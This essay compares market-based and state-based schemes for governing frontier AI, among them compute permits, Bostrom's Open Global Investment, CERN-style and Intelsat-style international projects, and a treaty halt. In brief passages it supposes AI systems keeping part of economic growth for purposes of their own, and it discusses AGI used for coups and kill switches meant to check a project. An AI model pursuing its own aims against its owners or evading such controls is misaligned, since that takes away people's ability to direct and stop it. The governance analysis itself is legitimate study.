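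A cap may itself push developers to become more efficient. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, argues that American export controls on chips had this effect on Chinese developers, and that one of them, DeepSeek, matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. Calero warns of an "overhang", meaning unused progress that accumulates while a limit is in force. As the overhang grows, more groups can afford to exceed the limit, and each has more to gain by doing so. If the government then lifted the limit, capabilities could jump.

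For Bornstein and Bedi, however, efficiency is the goal. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and small companies compete, so their system has a different target from Christoph's. It would limit the power that companies use to run finished models for consumers and leave training alone, because they fear that a cap on development would damage research. The government would give each company free allowances according to the formula

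*A = O × B × C*,

where *O* is the amount of computation the company performs, *B* is a benchmark for energy per computation, and *C* is an adjustment that could, for example, reward clean energy. A company more efficient than the benchmark could sell its surplus. They make the allowances free to prevent "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid paying.

They prove that a company would compute less under this system. In their model, a company's losses from poor performance are 1/*xᵏ* when it performs *x* computations, and each computation costs *a*. It does best by choosing

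*x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))*.

If allowances trade at a price *b* per computation, the company's cost per computation rises from *a* to *a + b*, and the amount it computes, *x*, falls. If *k* is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the computation itself, the company would compute about 29% less.

This scheme could save a good deal of electricity, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Allowances rise with output, so if every company doubled its computation, the government would issue twice as many until it lowered the benchmark. A company could also train a dangerous model without using any allowances. Bornstein and Bedi do expect some safety benefit, because they worry about a few companies having unchecked power over AGI. That is a real concern, but in the race model more competitors generally mean more risk.

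### Training outside the system

Christoph says computing power is even better suited to measurement than carbon, because companies already meter, log and bill it. *Governing Through the Cloud* supports part of this. It finds that cloud providers largely have the information to tell large-scale training from ordinary use and to measure how much computing power the training used. Developers with their own data centres would need other checks. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists 20 mechanisms that could be built into hardware for monitoring, verification and enforcement, but notes that engineers have barely examined the ones that policy proposals rely on.

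Random audits deter cheating only if the penalties are very large. If inspectors audit one run in ten and always detect cheating, the fine for a developer that avoids buying $600 million of permits must be more than $6 billion. A small company could not pay that, and a fine would not undo the training of a dangerous model.

A national cap would not bind other countries, and an international one is harder to agree on. In "Plan A", a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues, countries confine AI-driven industry to closely monitored special economic zones and cap their production of computing hardware and robots. They sell permits to the highest bidder and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, write that in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so the dividend matters a great deal.

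*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds a tradable permit scheme equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Companies would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they would have to pay before they built anything. But a narrow group would still own the machines, and the public would receive only some of the proceeds.

Somebody might also train AI secretly on ordinary consumer computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that this would take 5% to 10% of all the computers in the world, too many for even the Chinese government to use in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A might extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips or require a design that cannot train AI. Better algorithms would also make secret training easier by reducing the number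 of computers needed. If the computing power needed halved every year, the share of the world's computers required would fall from 10% to 1.25% in three years.

### Lessons from Europe's carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, shows that a cap can work. According to the European Commission, emissions in the sectors the system covers have fallen by about half, and The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* reports that they are on course for a 62% cut by 2030. Permits did not cause all of the decline. Emissions from German industrial plants in the system fell by 5.5% in 2025, but Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes this largely to the weak economy.

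The system also began badly. Governments issued too many permits, prices crashed, and regulators had to tighten the cap. Christoph finds the recovery encouraging. But climate change builds up over decades, so a few lax years in a carbon market add only a limited amount to the problem. In an AI market, somebody might train a dangerous system during a single lax year.

The EU carbon market's success has not ended the lobbying either. In July 2026, under pressure from industry and from countries such as Italy and Poland, the Commission proposed letting companies keep some free permits until 2038 instead of 2034, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*. The proposal would also slow the annual reduction in the cap from 4.4% to 3.7% in 2031–2035 and 1.7% in 2036–2040, Clean Energy Wire reports. WWF and other analysts expect the proposal to add about 2 billion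 tonnes of emissions, Dwyer (2026) reports in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

In September, member states backed a separate plan to give energy-intensive industries about 88 million more free permits, worth around €6 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU backs €6b savings for energy sector, but at emissions cost*. Free permits mainly affect who pays, while the slower reduction in the cap allows more pollution. The July proposal is not yet law. *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje*, from the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update, reports that the European Parliament is divided over how fast the cap should fall and that its environment committee has postponed its vote to 7 December.

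Permits do give some people a reason to defend a strict cap. Companies that have saved permits lose money if the government issues more. The government may also earn more by selling fewer. In the earlier illustration, if demand is as expected, 900 permits would bring in $9 billion, but 600 would sell for $25 million each and bring in $15 billion. A government that owned AI shares would instead have an incentive to issue more permits.

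Even so, an AI cap would face much greater pressure than Europe's. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 50% a year, and European industry is already fighting a cut of 4.4%. The companies resisting these cuts would be among the richest in the world, and they could argue that each reduction helped a foreign rival. Calero suggests setting the path of restrictions in advance, so that they tighten or loosen automatically unless somebody overrides them. But Europe also set its path in advance, and the Commission now wants to change it.

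## Are these proposals anything more than existing capitalism?

Under all the proposals so far, private companies would still build transformative AI with investors' money, in the hope of profit. Critics suspect that this is capitalism under another name, and Bostrom partly agrees. He introduced Open Global Investment (OGI) on the forum LessWrong as "basically the status quo", or more precisely as a model that the present industry imperfectly approximates.

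"Capitalism" has many meanings, but four of its features matter here:

1. Control follows capital. People gain a say in a company by owning shares, and more shares bring more votes.
2. Owners keep the surplus, meaning whatever is left after costs and taxes.
3. Funding depends on expected returns. A project gets money if investors think it will pay.
4. Developers compete for customers, staff and investors.

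The AI industry has all four, though it has the first only loosely, since Anthropic's founders have about 61% of the general votes but only about 10% of the profits. A version of OGI with one vote per share would be more capitalist than Anthropic in this respect, because control would be proportional to the number of shares owned.

| Mechanism | Control | Surplus | Funding | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
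| OGI-N (several companies) | Follows capital, among more owners | Goes to more owners | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| OGI-1 (one company) | Follows capital, among more owners | Goes to more owners | Unchanged, perhaps with subsidies | Largely ends in the host country |
| Sanders bill | State gets half the votes | Public gets half | New investors get half the return | Unchanged |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers can refuse cover | Premiums reduce it | Dangerous projects return less | Unchanged, unless one insurer covers everybody |
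| Compulsory private regulators | Regulators can forbid a project | Fees reduce it | Forbidden projects return nothing | Unchanged between developers |
| Tradable permits | State limits total computing power | Permit costs reduce it | Large training runs return less | Developers also compete for permits |

Only the Sanders bill would take a large part of both control and surplus from private owners, and only OGI-1 would end much of the competition. Even OGI-1 has precedents, such as the English East India Company, which had shareholders, dividends and a royal charter that kept competitors out.

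None of these mechanisms removes the link between funding and returns, and several rely on it. A premium or a permit price deters a company only because its investors care about profit. Safety research with no prospect of profit would be as hard to fund as it is now, unless a government paid for it with the money it raised.

### What would change if a government adopted OGI?

One commenter on Bostrom's paper could not see what it proposed. Half a dozen companies are already racing to build superhuman AI, and to the commenter the paper seemed to call this a governance model and let events unfold. Bostrom answered that governments would still act, by regulating companies or perhaps partnering with them, rather than running an AGI project themselves or handing it to an international body.

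Algon concedes that versions of OGI with several companies are "not hugely different from the status quo". In Algon's comparison, the leaders of AI laboratories control development today, but under OGI they would share control with the host government, and OGI would need more new rules than the present system. Many of these ratings are Algon's own judgements, and a government that wants more control over AI companies can already pass laws to get it.

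Events since 2025 are a better test. When Bostrom wrote, ordinary people had little access to shares in the leading private developers, and a commenter suggested that compulsory stock-market listing would be a key step towards OGI. SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed voluntarily, so the most distinctive part of OGI has partly come about without any government adopting it. However, Bostrom's ideal version would also spread voting power, which the founders have kept.

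Bostrom never claimed that the model was new, and he suggests that anyone who favours it should perhaps resist moves away from it, such as nationalisation. This is a good answer to the complaint that OGI proposes nothing, because keeping the present arrangement is a real choice when a senator wants half of every AI company and the president is considering stakes in two of them. But it doesn't answer people who think the present arrangement is dangerous. One commenter complained that the paper never seriously discusses why anyone might dislike the status quo.

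His argument that old institutions are more reliable than new ones has a similar limit. Courts have long experience of protecting owners, but this does not help them decide which AI model is too dangerous to build. They can also be slow to protect owners. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US military seized the land in 1876–77, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled this an illegal taking and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back. Bostrom cites the case to show how weak treaties are. But the constitutional right to compensation also took a century to produce any money, and the money was no substitute for what the owners had lost, which could be true for foreign shareholders in AGI Corp too.

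### Why should the rich decide?

Another commenter objected that OGI's auction chooses people for their wealth when the task calls for wisdom, compassion and a commitment to the common good. The commenter also thought that Bostrom had mistaken a problem of unchecked power for one of distribution. Every tyrant so far has been mortal and has had limited knowledge, but somebody who controlled AGI might escape both limits.

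Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person under OGI, but argues that they would probably have even less over an American state project or a company that sold no shares to the public. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and could let those people vote on how to use the shares.

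This would be expensive. At Anthropic's offer price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, a stake in proportion to population would cost about $180 per person. A country of 50 million people would pay roughly $9 billion. If it could spare only $1 billion, it would own less than 0.07% of the company, about a ninth of its share of the world's population. Its ordinary shares also could not outvote Anthropic's founders.

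The comparison with a state project is still reasonable. Elections don't reliably select for wisdom either, and a president who controlled AGI might be harder to remove than a chief executive. Bostrom also has practical reasons to doubt that the United Nations could run a better project. Governments and funders might refuse to support it, and the project would take years to set up and have to keep secrets while employing staff from nearly 200 countries. No international organisation runs a leading AI project today.

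These arguments are about who should build AGI. The critic also worried about who could restrain its owners, which an organisation can do without running a laboratory. Bostrom's question is therefore a better defence of OGI against other ways of building AGI than of selling votes.

### Profit and rivalry

A third complaint in the discussion was that the profit motive corrupts people. The commenter argued that companies may select staff who will act against the public interest, or persuade or coerce them to do so, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did. Bostrom replied that government officials, heads of university departments and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. When the commenter suggested comparing measures of corruption, Bostrom doubted that academic studies would settle the question. He would instead ask how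 far one trusts the particular people likely to lead the companies and those likely to run a government project.

His reply holds for people who betray their organisation's purpose. But tobacco executives who played down the dangers of smoking were doing what their shareholders paid them to do. A company can do great harm while everyone in it does their job well, and more honest leaders would help only if they were willing to give up profit.

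Some critics go further and describe corporations as misaligned optimisers, a term for AI systems that pursue a goal their makers did not really want. On this view, a company that maximises profit is a slow version of the AI that people fear, and nobody should put it in charge of building a faster one. The comparison is useful up to a point, since both would ignore any harm that their goal leaves out. But a company consists of people, who have other aims and can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. This difference is real today, but it would shrink if AI systems replaced most of the staff.

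*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* is sympathetic to markets but reaches an equally gloomy conclusion. The potential profits from AI are enormous, and companies have little reason to take the risk of extinction into account because it is an externality. Governments are supposed to correct externalities, but people disagree about whether this harm is real and when it would come, and politicians do not understand the technology. The paper therefore concludes that politicians are very unlikely to steer markets towards long-term safety.

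If that is right, OGI fails twice, because the companies would chase profit and the government would fail to restrain them. But that view is too pessimistic as a general rule. European governments capped carbon emissions despite uncertainty and lobbying, and American regulators can shut down a nuclear plant. Both groups had decades to learn, though, and Bostrom himself expects AI to move faster than ordinary regulation can.

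Capitalism is easier to defend against the charge that it causes rivalry than against objections to profit. The United States began the Manhattan Project, a state programme with no shareholders, largely because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Abolishing private AI companies would end their competition for customers but leave the competition between countries. OGI is at least meant to reduce that competition by letting each side own part of the other's companies.

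### Paying people for creating the danger

Bostrom's paper is most vulnerable to an objection from Wei Dai, a cryptographer. As Algon summarises it, OGI would reward the leaders of AI companies and their early investors for increasing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, partly to avoid endorsing the creation of another AI laboratory. Anthropic's value has since risen about 1,500-fold, although an early investor would have gained less because the company has issued many new shares.

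Dai's argument is about incentives as well as fairness. If governments promise to protect such fortunes, people have more reason to start the next risky company, while those who decline for moral reasons get nothing.

Another participant replied that one small investor's refusal makes no difference because the founders can find the money elsewhere, and that the investor could instead take a stake and criticise the company publicly. Others disagreed. They thought early money was harder to replace, and that Anthropic had attracted much of its first staff because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it. They also thought investors who criticised a company might be shut out of later funding rounds. A critic who owns shares also loses money whenever a new regulation lowers their price.

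That last point is a particular problem for OGI. Bostrom wants powerful people in many countries to own shares so that they will resist expropriation. But a minister with $1 million in AGI Corp would lose $100,000 if a safety rule reduced the company's value by 10%, and might see the rule as much like expropriation. Spreading ownership among more influential people would therefore give more of them a personal financial reason to oppose strict regulation.

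Bostrom gave Dai two answers. The first is that the economy does not generally reward people according to their effect on existential risk, and he thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Praise and blame may be a better way to judge what they did. The second is that governments could add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10% on income or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of national income.

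The first answer is a persuasive argument against punishing people for past actions, but a weaker one against changing the rewards for future actions. If a tax on profits from future models were announced now, investors would know about it before they put in more money.

The tax in his example would also miss most of the people Dai had in mind. The seven founders' stakes in Anthropic were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or about $21 billion each. Their shares would have to rise almost 50-fold before any of them reached the $1 trillion threshold. A lower threshold would reach them, but a careful founder would still owe as much as a reckless one with the same profit. Robin Hanson's proposed damages for near misses, which one commenter suggested might be enough, would come closer to addressing Dai's concern because they depend on dangerous conduct.

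Other participants wanted to remove the reward. They suggested that the first employees of an AI company accept fixed salaries and no shares, or that the owners of several companies sign a pledge to give up part of their power. The pledge is the cleverer idea, because it would take effect only if all the owners signed, so nobody would have to go first. Neither proposal would deal with people who want power more than money. Sam Altman took no shares in OpenAI in its early years, but he still wanted to run it.

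### Would a stopgap become permanent?

Bostrom intends OGI mainly for the years before superintelligence and expects governance to need fundamental changes after that. The commenter who objected to selection by wealth doubted that anybody could make those changes, because an AGI company might by then be the most powerful organisation in history and its owners would use that power to protect their position.

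*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that this could lead to a static society with a "locked-in ruling caste". The blogger Scott Alexander explains the economics in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich through talent or effort. AI also gives everybody equally good investment advice, so every fortune grows at the same rate. A person who starts with 1,000 times as much as her neighbour will still have 1,000 times as much after the economy has grown a millionfold. Governments also lose one of their reasons for sharing wealth and power, because they no longer need an educated workforce.

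Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt this future, some deliberately wild. The rich might divide their fortunes among thousands of children. The galaxy has 400 billion stars and there are about 3,000 billionaires, so most colonies would have no billionaire. The worst inequality might be between generations. If investments grew 1,000-fold in a year, somebody who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, and people born afterwards might never catch up.

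The most plausible of the eight is that voters would tax the rich. People who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs them may be less generous to immortal ones who do no work. Alexander finds this pretty likely, and some simple arithmetic shows how it could work. Assume that all wealth grows at the same rate, that nobody spends any of it, and that each year the government takes a fraction *τ* of everybody's wealth and shares the money equally. Someone who starts with *k* times the average will after *t* years have

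*1 + (k − 1)(1 − τ)^t*

times the average. The rate of growth drops out, so the tax works equally well in a slow economy and an explosive one. At 2% a year, the gap between a rich person and the average halves every 34 years. But a founder who began with 100,000 times the average would need about 570 years to come down to twice the average, or about 220 years if the tax were 5%.

A moderate tax would eventually dissolve a ruling class of AI investors unless they abolished the tax first, and they would have centuries to try. Bostrom's openness to progressive taxation therefore answers the argument about permanent inequality only if the government stays independent of the people it taxes.

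Alexander makes much the same point. He suggests that people worried about permanent inequality might focus on keeping the government democratic, for example by checking whether an AI is instructed to obey its developer or the US government when the two conflict. He also liked OpenAI's old limit on profits, which the company was already planning to abandon when he wrote. Investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the rest went to a non-profit. Such a limit would have applied to an investor who bought into Anthropic at $1 billion, unless later share issues had reduced their stake by more than 93%. It would also have changed the second capitalist feature directly, by fixing in advance how much of the surplus owners could keep.

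*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that fears of permanent oligarchy repeat a mistake Karl Marx made. Marx saw early industrialists accumulating capital and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose and political power spread. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained huge early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its global market today. People who own a resource trade it to those who can use it better, and if they hoard it, high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up a company that becomes too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

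The history is good evidence that dominant companies decline, but weaker evidence about what happens to their owners. Rockefeller became richer after the break-up because he kept shares in the successor companies and the shares rose in price. The argument also relies on outsiders who can invent a substitute. In the future that Alexander describes, AI does the inventing, and the people with the most capital own the most AI. Competition might still weaken one AI company by strengthening another, but the same investors could own both.

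Bostrom raises the possibility that inequality might hardly matter. If one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone now alive could have about ten solar systems. He does not rely on this. Generous people may change, others may claim the galaxies, and many people want more than others have as well as enough for themselves. Even if someone made such a gift, it would relieve poverty without giving the recipients any control over the giver.

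### Keeping a stake and giving up control

Some writers welcome these proposals' reliance on markets. Goldstein and Salib argue that even a brilliant AI planner could not replace markets, because much of the information an economy needs is knowledge that people cannot put into words and reveal only when they choose between products at particular prices. This is a strong argument for using markets to decide what AI should produce, but it does not show that markets can handle dangers that prices don't reflect.

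One enthusiast for markets goes much further and compares humanity to a start-up founder who may have to choose between controlling a small company and owning a share of a large one. If people insist on running every important institution themselves, more efficient institutions run by AI may overtake theirs. On this view, people would be wiser to give up control early and own as much as possible of the institutions that replace theirs. They would turn their political influence into tradable assets, let AI systems compete so that none could charge much for its work, and pay for any regulations they needed, if necessary by hiring lobbyists.

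A short calculation shows what the plan requires. Suppose people own all the capital at first, but AI systems keep a fraction *a* of its growth for purposes of their own. If total capital grows by a factor *G*, the share that people still own is

*G^(−a)*.

With millionfold growth, people would keep about half of everything if AI systems took 5% of the growth, but only about 6% if they took 20%. These shares would be the same whether the growth took a decade or a century.

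Half of an economy a million times larger would be a very good outcome. But it depends on AI systems that serve their owners almost perfectly and on laws that continue to protect human property after people no longer control the legislature. People who start without capital would have little to invest. The plan also accepts that some AI systems will try to do harm, and owning investments would not protect anyone from extinction. Bostrom's model is far more cautious, since it keeps a human government that can forbid things.

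### Does an old arrangement count as governance?

The charge that OGI is not new is a weak objection by itself, because an old arrangement can still govern. The United States has licensed nuclear plants for decades, and the licences still have an effect. A new institution might also have no power to stop anything. The more important question is who would limit the danger, check compliance and halt a project.

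One useful way to test a proposal is to remove one part and see what the rest can still do. OGI's worldwide shareholding may spread profits and ease tensions between countries, but nearly all of OGI's protection against dangerous AI comes from government rules, which could apply just as well to a privately owned company.

With permits, the safety comes from the cap, and trading only lets developers decide among themselves how to meet it. Compulsory insurance and private regulation also depend on the state, but their markets can contribute more to safety, because insurers may notice dangers that officials would miss and private regulators may design better tests than the government could.

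These proposals combine markets with public rules, but existing capitalism has always done that too. Goldstein and Salib define their liberalism as markets that democracies govern to correct market failures, and point out that every advanced liberal country already mixes markets and democracy. They would adapt these institutions to AI instead of replacing them, though they accept that the changes may have to be radical. For example, AI voters that could easily be copied might overwhelm an election. The more new duties a proposal places on companies, the further it departs from the present system. Such duties could come from compulsory cover for catastrophes, a regulator whose refusal stops a project, or a shrinking limit on computing power. OGI leaves its safety rules open, so it might add many such duties or none.

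A commenter noticed how convenient this openness is. The commenter preferred an international scheme that would restrict harmful ways of making money from AI and offer contracts and prizes for uses such as clean water and education. Bostrom replied that all of this would be consistent with OGI. But he also recommends OGI because it needs no massive government funding and because AI companies and their investors could accept it. The commenter pointed out that an expensive scheme the companies disliked would have neither advantage. Bostrom answered that governments could choose whether to spend the money, and that companies would dislike nationalisation even more. Both points are fair, but the trade-off remains. A mild version of OGI would be easy to adopt because it would require little of AI companies, while a version strict enough to stop a profitable project would meet much of the resistance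 that Bostrom expects more radical plans to meet.

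## What would a non-market governance structure have to change?

A governance structure clearly different from the market would give votes to people or states instead of shareholders. It would owe the surplus to the public, pay for work that nobody expected to be profitable, and end the rivalry between developers. It would also let someone stop a project even if its owners objected. None of the leading designs does all of this, and the one with the strongest power to stop projects leaves private ownership almost unchanged.

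### Replacing the four features

Votes in a worldwide project could go to people or to countries. With one vote per person, India and China would together have more than a third of the votes and the United States about 4%. With one vote per country, Iceland would have as much say as India. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government, argues against both systems. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. One vote per person would be open to manipulation, because AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, for instance by creating digital citizens.

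If a country with 30% of the voters doubled its number of voters every year while every other country's stayed the same, it would have 46% of the votes after one year and 63% after two. Forethought would therefore fix each country's voting weight in advance, but acknowledges that the weights could become very disproportionate as populations changed.

Public ownership does not settle who gets the surplus. A state could spend the profits of an AGI project on its army, and the citizens who own the project on paper would receive nothing. The founding law would have to create a duty to the public, such as a duty to pay everyone, publish the results for free or sell a service at cost.

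Funding would have to come from people who do not expect their money back. An investor will pay for a year of testing that delays a release only if the delay protects the company's value. A government can pay for the testing out of taxes, but the budget then depends on politicians who may lose interest.

States can end rivalry by merging the competing projects or by imposing the same limit on all of them. Either method works only among the countries that agree to it.

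The power to stop a project depends heavily on what happens when the people in charge disagree. Under the Sanders bill, an evenly split board could not order managers to halt a release, so the release would go ahead. If the project needed approval before it could start, the same split would block it. One stubborn official could then block a harmless project, but that delay would be easier to correct than a catastrophe.

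### A national project on the Manhattan model

The US government financed, owned and directed the Manhattan Project, and hired private companies as contractors. An AGI project on this model could replace all four capitalist features inside one country. Officials would control it, the state would own what it produced, taxes would pay for it, and the government could close or absorb competing companies.

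These changes would not make the governance structure democratic. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and even they received minimal information. Most members of Congress therefore funded the weapon without knowing about it, and voters could not judge the project at an election.

Having no shareholders did not make the Manhattan Project easy to stop, either. The United States had begun it largely because it feared a German bomb, but continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, about 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing.

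An AGI project could concentrate even more power. Bostrom points out that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and might therefore lend itself to coups. Soldiers and officials would be less able to restrain a president by refusing to cooperate if AGI could do their work.

Forethought replies that a private project could be just as dangerous. Company boards weren't designed to govern political power, and a chief executive with an obedient AGI could ignore the board. Forethought also expects the government to take over a private project once the stakes become clear, but hastily and without involving other countries.

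This is a good argument for putting AGI under an elected government, but not for the Manhattan model, because secrecy removed most of the democratic restraint on that project. A modern version could answer to a committee of legislators with access to everything and the power to cut off funds. The US Congress has overseen the intelligence agencies through such committees since the 1970s, with mixed results. Some secrecy would still be needed, because anyone who stole the project's work could use it, so the public would have to trust the committee's judgement.

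### A laboratory that belongs to several states

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that states can share a project without basing votes on how much each one pays. Under its convention, published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1960), each member state has one vote in the governing council regardless of its contribution, but loses that vote if it falls too far behind on payments. The convention, reprinted in Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2025), also rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* explains that CERN takes only public money to protect its decisions from private interests.

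An AI laboratory could not safely copy all of CERN's openness. A hostile state can do little harm with a particle measurement, but it could use a stolen AI model immediately. Bostrom worries about secrecy here, as he does with a UN project, particularly if diplomatic protection covered some of the staff.

*Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, would deal with this by setting different levels of access. National representatives would form the laboratory's board, and companies would only advise it. Partners could join less sensitive programmes freely, but only the most trusted would see the rest. The laboratory would publish its early models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers for customers to use remotely.

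These precautions are sensible, but they bring back some features of the market. Licences would earn money, and companies could fund particular programmes in exchange for some of the intellectual property. The legal form that CFG favours also allows members to share profits. But governments would keep control of the laboratory, which is the most important difference between it and a company.

A bigger problem is that the laboratory might not matter much. CFG estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Anthropic raised more than twice as much when it went public. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version would be a new laboratory two or three generations behind the leaders. It might do useful research, but it could not make the leaders slow down.

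More ambitious versions would replace the leading developers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, describes a civilian project that would become the leading developer over time, though he admits the idea is far from ready for policymakers. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes bringing frontier training into one facility and adding an international inspection agency. Under this plan, only countries that verifiably committed to safe practices could import large numbers of chips.

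*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the heads of the leading companies are unlikely ever to agree to merge their laboratories. Governments could force them to by banning frontier training outside the merged laboratory. But a government able to enforce that ban would not need the merger to stop a dangerous project.

Critics also worry that a treaty would take too long. CERN's was fairly quick, opening for signature on 1 July 1953 and entering into force on 29 September 1954 (*Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, 1953). CFG would avoid a new treaty by using existing EU law, under which a joint supercomputing programme began work ten months after it was proposed. But neither agreement required any country to give up a lead in a race. A treaty that required the United States and China to close their own AI projects would probably take much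 longer, unless something had badly frightened both.

### Intelsat, a business owned by governments

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. In 1962 Congress passed the law that led to Intelsat, the founding countries signed an agreement in 1964, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

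Intelsat's member countries invested money, paid to use the satellites and earned returns. Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system, which at first gave the United States 60.1%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed about a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead without Europe if those three countries agreed.

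A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40% and created an assembly in which every country had one vote. But the second of Intelsat's three bodies still weighted votes by use, and countries' shares determined who sat on the third, the board that ran the organization from day to day.

Intelsat was still partly a market. Members gained votes by using the system, investors kept the returns, and private companies competed to build the satellites. COMSAT, the private American company that managed the network for its first 15 years, issued half its shares to telecommunications carriers and half to the general public.

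Even so, Intelsat built a satellite system that poor countries could use, which the market probably would not have done. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own satellites. Most of those calls went to Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted to win those countries over from the Soviet Union. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which need much cheaper ground stations.

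This public purpose lasted only as long as powerful governments wanted it. Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and its rules extended the cuts to poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to win those countries over. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and its shares were publicly traded from 2013 to 2020.

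The Soviet Union launched Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat, in 1971, but it remained tiny by comparison. Intersputnik's small size is only mild reassurance about AI, because the Soviet Union lagged in satellite technology and had little need for a global network, as most of its long-distance calls were domestic. China is much closer to the United States in AI and has strong military and commercial reasons to continue alone.

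### Forethought's international AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an AI project based on Intelsat. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission for any training run outside the project above 10²⁷ computing operations.

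The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that neither trained frontier models nor attacked members, whether or not they joined. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone and block anything it disliked. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

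The requirement for six founders could be the only real limit on American power. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself. Forethought includes the six-founder rule in its main proposal but leaves it out of the draft treaty, which would be a serious omission if a real treaty repeated it.

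People outside the United States would also have much less influence per head. An American would have roughly four times the voting weight of someone in another founding country, and the nine founders together have only about 9% of the world's population. Forethought argues that this exclusion matters less than it seems, because moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people adds only about one more. This is a reasonable way to think about avoiding a dictatorship, but it is less persuasive to someone who has no representation because their country cannot afford a share.

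The most important difference from a company is physical. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six founders to agree. Forethought intends these measures, like Bostrom's remote switch, to prevent an American takeover, but they could also stop an unsafe project. If each founder could use the kill switches alone, a country as small as New Zealand could halt the development of AGI.

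The project would keep investors, returns and votes in proportion to equity, so it would remain partly a market. Unlike OGI, it would reserve those votes for states and forbid members to compete with it. That would be a major sacrifice for existing companies. Bostrom doubts they would find contract work as attractive as running their own AGI projects, but Forethought hopes much larger training budgets would persuade them.

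Those budgets would be hard to raise. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founding countries would invest in proportion to their equity, so the American share of one such run would be $520 billion. Forethought suggests that allies could also pressure Washington. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought concedes that such threats are far from likely now, but thinks governments would act very differently if they knew AGI was close. They would have to realize this early enough to set up the project before a company built AGI.

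The plan would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought would gladly accept this in exchange for a project with enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. For anyone who doubts that the project would slow down, the larger training runs are a serious drawback.

### An agreed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants states to stop frontier development instead of sharing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

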